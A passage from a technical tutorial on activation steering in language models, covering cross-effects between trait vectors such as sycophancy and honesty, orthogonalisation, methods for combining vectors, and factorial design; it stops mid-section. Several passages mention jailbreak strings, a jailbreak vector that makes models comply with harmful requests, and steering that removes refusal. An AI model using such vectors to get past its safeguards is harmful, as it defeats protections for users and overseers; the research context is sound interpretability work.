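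Too high a dose creates cross-effects as well as bad text. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, normally discarded any combination of layer and dose for which the average KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities exceeded 0.1 on ordinary harmless requests. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better, but side effects often more than doubled.

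Steering with random vectors shows how much change comes from disturbing the model at all. In Ong and colleagues' control, a random vector moved scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the normal dose, although they checked just six combinations. Random vectors had a larger effect when Scherbakov and colleagues steered models that had received a jailbreak, a string of text optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, safety-related vectors cut the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, while random vectors at the same dose cut it to 0.377. A large disturbance in any direction could therefore produce about a third of the apparent effect.

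Random directions may also be too easy a comparison, because the model weakens them more than it weakens concept vectors. At block 10 of Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward network removed about 34% of a push along a random direction but only 19% of a push along a concept vector. A stricter control is a difference in means computed after shuffling the labels in the contrast set, scaled to the same length as the trait vector. Shuffling removes the trait, but the resulting vector still lies along directions in which real activations vary.

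### Similarity, noise and orthogonalising

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Trait vectors share components, so the cosine between two of them should be compared with those of other trait pairs, not with those of random directions, which typically have a magnitude of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. In Qwen3-8B, the median cosine between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163, so a sycophancy vector and an honesty vector with a cosine of that size would be no more alike than an ordinary pair of traits.

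When two vectors are very similar, the gap between them may be only extraction noise. The vectors for warmth and empathy, for example, have a cosine of 0.943, so they are about 19 degrees apart. To measure the noise, Scherbakov and colleagues split each concept's stories into two halves of 500 per pole and built a vector from each half. The two vectors for the same concept had a median cosine of about 0.995, or roughly 6 degrees. The researchers then compared each concept with its nearest neighbour, using vectors from different halves so that chance features of shared stories couldn't make the two concepts look more alike. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

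The precaution about halves matters more for a crossed contrast set, where both vectors come from the same replies. The test also needs a large enough sample. With eight stories per pole, two vectors for the same concept were more than 60 degrees apart, so it would have been impossible to distinguish warmth from empathy.

Passing the split-half test shows that two datasets differ consistently, but not that the two constructs differ. Scherbakov and colleagues built separate vectors for the same concept from each of the two generator models' stories, and the median cosine between them was only about 0.87, or 30 degrees. Changing the generator therefore typically rotated a vector by more than the angle between the warmth and empathy vectors. A harder version of the test is to put one generator's stories in each half and check whether vectors for the same trait still agree better across generators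 than vectors for two different traits do.

A trait may also need more than one direction. Subspace overlap extends the comparison by taking the $k$ main directions of variation among the example-by-example differences for each trait. If the columns of $U_i$ and $U_j$ are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U_i^{\top} U_j \rVert_F^2}{k}$$

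where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5. With $k = 1$ the measure is just the squared cosine, so it loses the sign, and two opposite directions get a perfect 1. Ong and colleagues computed it only as a diagnostic, because they inject a single direction and overlap between the rest of the subspaces needn't affect the result.

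When two vectors do overlap, a common response is to orthogonalise them, which means subtracting from the second vector whatever lies along the first:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\perp} = \mathbf{v} - \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{u}}\,\mathbf{u}$$

Subtracting the overlap between two vectors guarantees a cosine of zero, but it doesn't guarantee that each vector changes only one trait. In the toy model, with sycophancy on the first axis and dishonesty on the second, the mixed sycophancy vector is (1, 0.6) and the mixed honesty vector is (−0.6, −1), with a cosine of −0.88. Subtracting the overlap from the honesty vector turns it into about (0.28, −0.47). It now lowers dishonesty by less than half as much as before, and it raises sycophancy, which the original lowered. Adjusting the sycophancy vector instead would give a different pair.

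If the traits share a mechanism, orthogonalising the vectors also removes the shared part, which is what the experiment is meant to find. Later layers can still mix the two, and at least one study of personality vectors still found interference after orthogonalising. Rebuilding the vectors from a crossed contrast set addresses the cause of accidental overlap and keeps any real overlap.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

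Ong and colleagues ran the most thorough published test of how single vectors affect other behaviours. Their 67 behaviours cover coding, research, tutoring, emotional support, creative writing and safety, plus general habits such as showing initiative. They built each vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, which is few by Braun's standard. They injected each vector at five evenly spaced doses across its coherent range and sampled four answers to each of 96 prompts at every dose, which came to about 128,000 answers per model.

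A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores $s_{jp}$ for behaviour $j$ against the dose $\alpha$ of vector $i$. The slope is

$$\hat{\beta}_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\, s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2}$$

where the sums run over all 20 answers to that prompt. The average slope over the $P = 96$ prompts is one entry, $M_{ij}$, of the cross-effect matrix. Its rows are the vectors, its columns are the behaviours, and the self-effects lie where a vector meets its own behaviour. To compare vectors with different dose ranges, they multiplied each slope by the width of the range.

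For example, suppose doses of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 give average scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 10 points per unit of dose. The doses span 0.04, so the cross-effect over the full range is 0.4 points.

The significance test divides the average slope by its standard error:

$$t_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\mathrm{SE}_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}_{ij}}{\sqrt{P}}$$

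$\mathrm{SD}_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the slope across the 96 prompts. If it were 30 in the example, the standard error would be about 3.1 and $t$ about 3.3. With more than 3,000 pairs per model, an ordinary 5% threshold would produce well over 100 false alarms even if no vector had any side effects. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the results declared significant.

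| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that passed validation | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant cross-effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of those effects, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance explained by the main pattern | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Pairs with opposite effects on each other | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Cross-effects explained by cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
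| Cross-effects explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

The average vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 others, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9. The clean selectivity that Vennemeyer and colleagues found for agreement and praise looks unusual by comparison, although they compared far fewer behaviours.

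Most of these side effects are related. A matrix can be written as a sum of patterns, each pairing one profile over vectors with one profile over behaviours. Here a single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variance. A vector that makes the model's answers more elaborate raises initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation together, and lowers brevity. After putting all behaviours on the same scale, the researchers found the equivalent of about five patterns of equal weight, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled versions of the matrix.

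Something about steering itself produces this pattern, which isn't simply a result of the judge giving long answers higher scores. Correcting the scores for length did not remove the pattern from the steered results, and on unsteered text the main pattern in the same 67 scores explains only about 10% of the variance.

In a test of two constructs, a cross-effect may have little to do with either of them. For example, an honesty vector that makes the model give longer explanations will probably increase any behaviour that such explanations contain. The size of a cross-effect also depends heavily on which behaviour is measured. The target behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in size, while the vector alone explained only 5 to 15%. Some behaviours change whichever vector the researcher injects, so it helps to compare the honesty vector's effect on sycophancy with the effects of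 a dozen unrelated vectors. Only an unusually large effect, or one with an unusual sign, points to a specific link between honesty and sycophancy.

Elaboration, the main pattern, does not explain all the effects. Removing it left the sign of between 80 and 85% of the significant effects unchanged, and in the Gemma models the effects on safety behaviours mostly lay outside it.

The scores are the weakest part of the study. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on the answers it re-scored (rank correlation 0.93), but two language models can make the same mistake about what a behaviour is. When one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ratings agreed with the judge's well enough to meet the preset standard on only four.

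### Asymmetric cross-effects

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards uncertainty disclosure makes it less thorough. The judge's rubric defines thoroughness as covering all relevant aspects of the question, and uncertainty disclosure as stating confidence, doubts and gaps in knowledge. The asymmetry may be because an exhaustive answer includes caveats, while an answer that focuses on doubts ends before it has covered everything.

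The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. A stricter test that required both effects to hold up confirmed all 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 it could test in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Cosine similarity, subspace overlap and other symmetric measures can't predict how two traits' effects on each other differ. If $f$ is such a measure, then $f(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) = f(\mathbf{v}_j, \mathbf{v}_i)$, so it gives one forecast for two effects. Suppose steering toward thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.3 points, and steering toward uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.2. Any nonzero forecast gets one of the signs wrong. The best compromise is the average, 0.05, which misses both effects by 0.25.

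Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine predicts cross-effects poorly. At least 74% of mutually significant pairs had matching signs, so a symmetric measure could have predicted most of them well. But the best of several versions of cosine explained at most 23% of the variation in cross-effects on behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best version differed between models. Researchers sometimes treat a vector as safe if it has a low cosine with the refusal direction, but this cosine had no positive correlation with the vector's measured effect on refusal in any of the three models.

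The asymmetry can arise simply because the direction that causes a behaviour (the steering direction $\mathbf{v}$) differs from the direction in which later layers, or a judge, would detect it (the readout direction $\mathbf{r}$). For example, thoroughness could have $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{r} = (1, -0.4)$, and uncertainty disclosure could have $\mathbf{v} = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{r} = (0.5, 1)$. A vector's effect on a behaviour is its dot product with that behaviour's readout direction, so each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. The thoroughness vector also raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.5, and the uncertainty vector lowers thoroughness by 0.4, although the two steering directions are at right angles.

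Ong and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea. From unsteered text, they trained a linear readout $\mathbf{r}_j$ for each behaviour and a linear map $W$ from the injection layer to a layer four or five further on. The forecast is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W\mathbf{v}_i)^{\top}\mathbf{r}_j$$

The method's rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. Among the effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine got the sign right for 66 to 75% of its own largest predictions, and the difference between the two methods was too small to confirm. The method is useful for deciding which side effects to look for first, but it is far too inaccurate to replace measuring them.

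Suppose thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure both depended on a single quantity $m$, each only rising or only falling as $m$ increased. If both rose with $m$, each vector would have to raise $m$ to produce its own behaviour, and so would raise the other behaviour too. If one rose and the other fell, each vector would lower the other behaviour. Either way, the two cross-effects would have the same sign. Reliably opposite signs therefore rule out this single-mechanism explanation, even before anybody combines the vectors. Matching signs leave the question open, since mixed vectors can produce them too.

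### The same trait through different methods and models

All of Ong and colleagues' vectors came from one recipe. Siu and colleagues varied the recipe, using five steering methods on three models to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias, and then tested each model on everything else across 18 datasets. They call the side effects entanglement and summarise them as

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

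where $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target behaviour and $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$. If steering raises one score by 10 points, lowers another by 10 and leaves a third alone, entanglement is about 8.2 points. Squaring removes the signs, so the summary shows how much else changed but not whether a model became, say, more or less sycophantic. For that, readers need the separate results for each dataset.

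Those results vary greatly by model and method. Steering against hallucination moved political views to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing refusal made Llama-3.1-8B much worse on explicit bias and everyday moral judgement but barely changed Qwen-2.5-7B on either. Within Llama-3.1-8B, one method for reducing unsupported claims also reduced a second kind of hallucination, in which the answer contradicts the text supplied with the question, while another method made that second kind worse.

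Siu and colleagues conclude that entanglement depends on the method, the model and the behaviour together. They don't claim to know why. Their design couldn't isolate the cause because the methods differ in several ways at once, including whether they add or remove a vector and whether they act on every token or only on those after the instruction. However, social behaviours such as sycophancy were among the most easily disturbed in every model, and reasoning hardly changed.

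A cross-effect is thus a fact about a particular vector in a particular model, and more evidence is needed to treat it as a fact about sycophancy and honesty. A minimal test is to build each vector in two ways, apply both versions in the same manner, and check whether the pattern of cross-effects stays the same. If the pattern changes with the construction method, the method is a better explanation than the traits. Claims about language models in general would also require tests on several model families.

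### What single vectors leave unmeasured

Even a perfect cross-effect matrix would be silent about combinations. Let $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ be the doses of two vectors. To a first approximation, the score for behaviour B is

$$s_B = s_0 + M_{AB}\,\alpha_A + M_{BB}\,\alpha_B + I\,\alpha_A\alpha_B$$

The first term is the unsteered score, the next two come from the matrix, and $I$ measures how much one vector changes the effect of the other. When researchers apply one vector at a time, either $\alpha_A$ or $\alpha_B$ is zero, so the last term is zero too. Testing each vector at more doses can show that the response to it is curved, as Ong and colleagues found for a minority of prompts, but it can't measure $I$, because the product of the two doses is still zero. The last term was zero for all 128,000 of their answers per model.

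Each vector's coherent dose range also applies only when that vector is used alone. Two vectors that each leave the text coherent at their maximum doses may make it incoherent together, because their combined change to the residual stream is larger than the change either makes alone.

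## Adding several vectors in one forward pass

An experimenter who adds both vectors has to decide where to add each one, how to scale it, and whether to keep the strengths used in the single-vector runs. Several published methods apply one vector differently when the other is present, which can invalidate an experiment.

### Where to add the vectors

The simplest scheme adds both vectors at the same layer $\ell$:

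$$\mathbf{h}'_{\ell} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell} + \alpha_A\mathbf{v}_A + \alpha_B\mathbf{v}_B$$

The alternative is to give each vector its own layer. Suppose vector A goes in at layer $a$ and vector B at a later layer $b$, and let $F$ stand for everything the model computes in between. The stream at layer $b$ is then

$$\mathbf{h}'_{b} = F(\mathbf{h}_{a} + \alpha_A\mathbf{v}_A) + \alpha_B\mathbf{v}_B$$

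Van der Weij and colleagues expected this scheme to cause interactions, because the later vector lands in activations that the earlier one has already changed. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) blames the same mismatch for failures when several personality vectors are active. But the interaction does not arise at the point of injection. If all four conditions process the same text, the interaction contrast in the stream at layer $b$ is

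$$\left[F(\mathbf{h}_a + \alpha_A\mathbf{v}_A) + \alpha_B\mathbf{v}_B\right] - F(\mathbf{h}_a + \alpha_A\mathbf{v}_A) - \left[F(\mathbf{h}_a) + \alpha_B\mathbf{v}_B\right] + F(\mathbf{h}_a) = 0$$

Any interaction must come from the layers after $b$, just as it must come from the layers after $\ell$ when both vectors are added at the same layer. But here several layers have already processed vector A before vector B is added, so swapping the two layers could change the result.

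### Length and dose

A raw difference-in-means vector is as long as the distance between the mean activations of its two sets of examples, and this distance is much larger for some traits than for others. *ORBIT* found that its longest trait vector in Llama-3.2-3B was 2.8 times as long as its shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth. If two vectors at right angles have lengths 2.8 and 1, their sum at equal doses has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer vector and 0.34 with the shorter.

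Many researchers therefore scale each vector to length 1 first:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha_A\frac{\mathbf{v}_A}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_A\rVert} + \alpha_B\frac{\mathbf{v}_B}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_B\rVert}$$

With both vectors scaled to unit length, their sum at equal doses has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Scaling only changes the dose numbers, since adding a raw vector of length 2.8 at dose 1 is the same as adding its unit vector at dose 2.8. This makes doses easier to compare, but two additions of equal length can still affect behaviour very differently.

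Adding overlapping vectors together also changes how far the activation moves along each direction. At layer 14, *ORBIT* reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. Adding the concise and expert vectors at unit length and a dose of 1 moves the activation 0.55 along each, while adding the casual and empathetic vectors in the same way moves it 1.46 along each. This makes steering harder to control, but it isn't an interaction, because the expert vector moves the activation 0.45 backwards along the concise direction whether or not the concise vector is present. The single-vector runs therefore already contain that movement and may show it as a cross-effect.

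The last choice is whether the joint run keeps the original doses or uses new ones, $\alpha'_A$ and $\alpha'_B$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha'_A\mathbf{v}_A + \alpha'_B\mathbf{v}_B$$

Averaging two vectors changes their tuning by halving each coefficient, so $\alpha'_A = \alpha_A/2$ and $\alpha'_B = \alpha_B/2$. Suppose vector A raises a behaviour by 30 points, vector B raises it by 20, and the effects are linear and independent. The sum of the vectors raises the behaviour by 50 points and their average by 25, so the average looks sub-additive even though the effects don't interact. With real vectors, halving a coefficient could also strengthen a trait if the original coefficient was past the trait's peak. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner than writing styles, so the same change in coefficient could strengthen one trait and weaken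 another.

### Five behaviours in Llama 2

Van der Weij and colleagues published the early result that most later papers cite. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the target behaviour, and measured the share of matching answers. They built a vector for each behaviour from 500 questions, then searched for the layer and steering strength with the largest effect, rejecting settings where the model gave the same answer more than 95% of the time.

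Their eight merged vectors covered every combination of three choices, which were whether to sum or average the vectors, whether to weight each one by the strength that worked best when it was used alone, and whether to add or subtract the result. They injected each merged vector at layer 15. None of the eight kept a substantial effect on wealth-seeking. For anti-immigration views, adding the merged vector generally lowered the score and subtracting it raised the score, the reverse of the intended effect. For myopia, adding the weighted sum worked better than adding the myopia vector alone, but subtracting it also made the model more myopic than it was without steering.

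Some of these failures may come from the doses. Averaging five vectors applies each at a fifth of its strength. The unweighted versions give every vector the same dose, although the best dose for a single vector at layer 15 ranged from 0.5 for agreeableness to 2 for myopia.

The researchers next added each vector at a different layer, with myopia at layer 11, wealth-seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and anti-immigration views at 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had when each vector was used alone. Steering anti-immigration views worked only with small coefficients, which moved agreeableness in the wrong direction. When all the vectors shared a coefficient of 1 or −1, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

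Van der Weij and colleagues concluded that interactions between layers do not substantially reduce the effect of steering. Their data only weakly support this, because they include no run of four of the five vectors alone at the same layer. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect even by itself, so its failure in the joint run isn't evidence of interference.

Later work doesn't consistently favour separate layers either. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) measured how steeply a judge's score for each trait rose with the dose while several vectors were active. With difference-in-means vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, the slope for power-seeking was 0.216 when the vectors were added at fixed, separate layers and 0.026 when they were averaged into one. In Mistral-7B, the averaged vector had the steeper slope, at 0.063 compared with 0.037. The average of four vectors contains only a quarter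 of each, so the gap in Llama may partly reflect a weaker dose.

### Writing preferences

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tested vectors for 36 writing preferences from the PLUME benchmark, such as rhyming, sarcasm and emojis. For each vector, the researchers chose layer 16 or 20 and the dose that gave the strongest expression of the preference while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then applied vectors in pairs and compared each preference's score, also out of 100, with its score when its vector was applied alone.

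| Way of combining | Points lost, Qwen2.5-7B | Coherence | Points lost, Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after orthogonalising the second vector | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Mean of the vectors at their tuned doses | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

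Every method lost more than 15 points, and one trait often dominated the other. The first three methods differed only when the two traits had the same tuned layer. Otherwise, all three injected each vector at its own layer.

The unit-vector methods kept the text coherent, probably because they steered more gently. They used the update

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{v}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert}$$

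with $\alpha$ set to twice the average length of the raw vectors at that layer. With two vectors, each push is then about as long as an average raw vector, which amounts to a dose of about 1. The search for the best single doses had started at 1 and gone up to 5. With four vectors, each push is only half as long. This would explain why the text became more coherent as the researchers added vectors while the traits faded, and they do suggest raising $\alpha$ with the number of traits.

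Even where the doses stayed the same, a loss of expression is only half of an interaction contrast. Let $s_A$ be the score for trait A. The study reports

$$s_A(\text{both}) - s_A(\text{A alone})$$

which is the effect of vector B when A is present. The interaction contrast also requires the effect of B when A is absent, $s_A(\text{B alone}) - s_A(\text{neither})$. Say formality scores 80 with its own vector and 55 once an emoji vector joins it. If the emoji vector also lowers the formality of unsteered text by 25 points, the effects are perfectly additive. If it leaves unsteered text as formal as before, the whole loss is an interaction.

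Which trait dominates may depend on how the model behaves without steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* divides its 19 traits into those natural to the model and those that steering can bring out. Among the 48 pairs with one trait of each kind, 26 were constructive, one trait dominated in 22, and none were destructive. All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that steering can bring out.

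### Language and conciseness

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* comes closer to a clean measurement, because each vector keeps its own best layer and dose when another joins it. The researchers scaled the vectors to unit length and used

$$\mathbf{h}'_{\ell_i} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell_i} + \alpha_i\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i^{(\ell_i)}$$

for each vector $i$ at its layer $\ell_i$, summing any vectors that shared a layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the language vector went in at layer 6 with a dose of 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with a dose of 6.

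Across four models, adding a language vector and a conciseness vector together generally did worse than a prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language, and results varied widely between languages. Adding a language vector and a jailbreak vector, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, did better than the equivalent prompt in all four models. The researchers suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles to each other. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers, especially for languages that the models split into more tokens.

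This evidence for their explanation is preliminary, as they acknowledge. The overlap appeared in late layers, but they added the vectors at early and middle ones. The conciseness score also counts tokens, so a Korean answer that needs more tokens than an English one to say the same thing will score as less concise even if the two vectors don't interfere.

Comparing steering with prompting can't settle whether they do, because prompting is a different way of getting the same output. The combined score doesn't show the cause either. It is the harmonic mean of language success, conciseness and relevance, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give the same result as 0.54 on all three. The single and joint runs also aren't quite comparable, since the model could write up to 512 tokens whenever the conciseness vector was active but only 64 when the language vector was alone. With a common token limit and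 separate scores, this design would provide most of what a factorial experiment needs.

### Rotations and learned gates

Orthogonalising the vectors is the easiest way to reduce interference between them, but it doesn't remove all of it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed each vector's overlap with another behaviour's direction at every layer, and the remaining vector could still produce the other behaviour. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) also found that interference remained. Activations for sycophancy and warmth did not separate cleanly along the two vectors, which the researchers attribute to examples that were designed to show only one trait but showed both.

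*ORBIT* rotates activations instead of adding to them. Each trait gets a plane with two axes: the difference in means, $\hat{\mathbf{b}}_k$, and the main direction in which the example pairs differ beyond that. The columns of a matrix $E$ are unit vectors at right angles that span all the planes together. For each token, the method measures how far the activation points away from each trait and combines the traits that need correcting:

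$$g_k = \max(0,\, -\mathbf{h}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{b}}_k), \qquad \mathbf{t} = \frac{\sum_k g_k\hat{\mathbf{b}}_k}{\lVert\sum_k g_k\hat{\mathbf{b}}_k\rVert}$$

It then turns the part of the activation inside the shared space towards $\mathbf{t}$, keeps that part's length, and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \lVert EE^{\top}\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\mathbf{t} + (\mathbf{h} - EE^{\top}\mathbf{h})$$

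An optional extra push helps when the trait is too weak for rotation to have much effect. If every $g_k$ is zero, the token passes through unchanged.

The average trait score for pairs drawn from deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B was 1.76 out of 10 without steering, 2.50 with summed vectors and 4.03 with *ORBIT*. Rotation may not explain all of *ORBIT*'s advantage, since *ORBIT* acts throughout the model while the summed vectors were added at one layer. But rotating separately for each trait worked much less well than *ORBIT*. When the researchers rotated fully for empathy and then sycophancy, or the reverse, sycophancy stayed near its unsteered score of 1.94 and empathy ended at 6.75 or 7.31, depending on the order. *ORBIT* reached 3.44 for sycophancy and 8.75 for empathy.

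A second kind of repair learns how strongly to apply each vector to each token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, call their method MAT-Steer. It gives each trait a vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}_k$ and a gate whose output lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \sum_k \sigma(\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b_k)\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_k$$

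Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The method then rescales the result to the activation's original length. Training makes activations from bad answers resemble those from good ones. It also penalises gates that open on good answers, gates that open too often, and vectors that are not at right angles to each other.

In Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 49.9% to 61.9%, and scores on tests of bias and toxicity by 8.6 to 9.5 points. Keeping the vectors at right angles doesn't seem to account for most of the benefit. Matching the activations alone gave 53.8% on the truthfulness test. Adding the right-angle penalty raised this to 54.4%, whereas adding the penalty on open gates raised it to 56.7%. Other groups have had less success with the method. On the *ORBIT* traits, it barely changed the scores, which rose from 1.42 to 1.51 for pairs.

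Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, also found MAT-Steer hard to tune, with the second trait often showing little effect. They keep ordinary difference-in-means directions $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_k$ and train only the doses, at every layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \sum_k (\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b_k)\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_k$$

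Each gate is first trained alone. The gates are then trained together, with every vector active, on answers that show all the traits. Across nine models and 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, adding the vectors at constant strengths scored 49.6 out of 100, separately trained gates 64.8, jointly trained gates 82.5, and prompting 72.4. *ORBIT* scored 48.2, so its advantage over summed vectors didn't carry over to these pairs.

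To describe how two interventions combine, Gurgurov and colleagues use an interference ratio. If the gates set doses $a_A$ and $a_B$, it is

$$\frac{\lVert a_A\hat{\mathbf{d}}_A + a_B\hat{\mathbf{d}}_B\rVert}{\lvert a_A\rvert + \lvert a_B\rvert}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 0.736 for constant doses, 0.765 for separately trained gates and 0.793 for jointly trained ones. The researchers read values closer to 1 as less cancellation, but two equal vectors at right angles don't cancel at all and still give a ratio of 0.71. If one of them is three times as long as the other, the ratio rises to 0.79, so the increase could come partly from less equal doses. The ratio also describes only the vectors being added, which can interact strongly in later layers even when it is 0.71, or produce perfectly additive behaviour when it is lower.

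### How a repair can hide or create an interaction

Adjusting the doses in the joint run can hide an interaction. Suppose a model agrees with false claims 10% of the time, and the rate depends on the doses of an agreement vector and an honesty vector as follows:

$$s = 10 + 30\,\alpha_A - 20\,\alpha_A\alpha_B$$

At doses of 1, the rate is 40% with the agreement vector alone, 10% with the honesty vector alone and 20% with both. The honesty vector cuts the agreement vector's effect from 30 points to 10, so the interaction contrast is −20. An engineer who wants both traits will raise the agreement dose, $\alpha_A$, until agreement recovers. At $\alpha_A = 3$ the joint rate is 40% again, and the contrast calculated from the four rates is zero, even though the honesty vector still interferes. A single score for the joint run would therefore miss the interference unless the report also stated that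 the run needed three times the agreement dose.

Learned gates make this kind of adjustment at every token and layer. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the two gates had the same sign in 39% of cases after joint training, down from 71%. A gate can therefore subtract a vector that it would add if the other vector were absent. Comparing the joint run with a single-vector run would then compare two different treatments.

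Rotations can also create an interaction between unrelated traits, even before any later layer processes the activation. For example, the four axes of two *ORBIT* planes might all be at right angles, and an activation might score −3 on trait A, 8.7 on A's second axis, −4 on trait B and 0 on B's second axis. Rotating for A alone raises A's score to 9.2 and leaves B's at −4. Rotating for B alone raises B's score to 4 and leaves A's at −3. Rotating for both gives 6 on A and 8 on B. Adding the rotation for B therefore lowers A's final score by 3.2, because the two traits share the activation's total length unequally.

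The main method in *SYNC* is unsuitable for another reason. At every token, it moves each vector to the layer most receptive to that vector's trait compared with the other traits. Its formula divides by the number of other traits, so it is undefined for the single-vector conditions.

### A default for measurement

For a construct test, the best default is a plain sum at one layer, with unit-length vectors and fixed doses:

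$$\mathbf{h}'_{\ell} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell} + x_A\,\alpha_A\hat{\mathbf{v}}_A + x_B\,\alpha_B\hat{\mathbf{v}}_B$$

The switches $x_A$ and $x_B$ are each 0 or 1, which gives the four conditions. Nothing else in the equation changes, so adding one vector can't alter how the experimenter applies the other. The vectors sum exactly at layer $\ell$, so any interaction in behaviour must come from later processing or from how the experimenter scores the answers. The model normalises the length of the stream before each step, which can mechanically produce an interaction and needs its own control.

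Adding both vectors at one layer sends them through the same later layers. This doesn't work for every pair. For example, a language vector may work only in early layers and a conciseness vector only in middle layers. Each vector can then be added at its own layer, as long as the single-vector runs use the same layer for it. Repeating the experiment with the layers swapped, or with both vectors at a shared layer where they still work, would show whether the interaction depends on the choice of layers.

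Before the main experiment, the experimenter should check that the text stays coherent with both vectors active. The PLUME results suggest that doses tuned for one vector will often be too strong for two. If doses of 6 and 4 break the text, the experimenter can lower them to, say, 3 and 2 in all four conditions. This weakens both traits, which matters little as long as both self-effects remain large enough to measure.

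## Designing the factorial experiment and computing the interaction

The four conditions needed to test two vectors are the cells of a 2×2 factorial design. Suppose A is an agreement vector and B is a praise vector. In one set of prompts, users state false claims, and a judge model scores from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer endorses the claim. In another set, users share their own writing, and the judge scores how much the answer praises it. Every prompt in both sets goes through all four cells. These are invented average scores:

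| Cell | Agreement score | Praise score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vector | 20 | 30 |
| A alone | 50 | 35 |
| B alone | 30 | 60 |
| Both | 45 | 65 |

### The interaction contrast

The interaction contrast compares what B does when A is present with what B does when A is absent:

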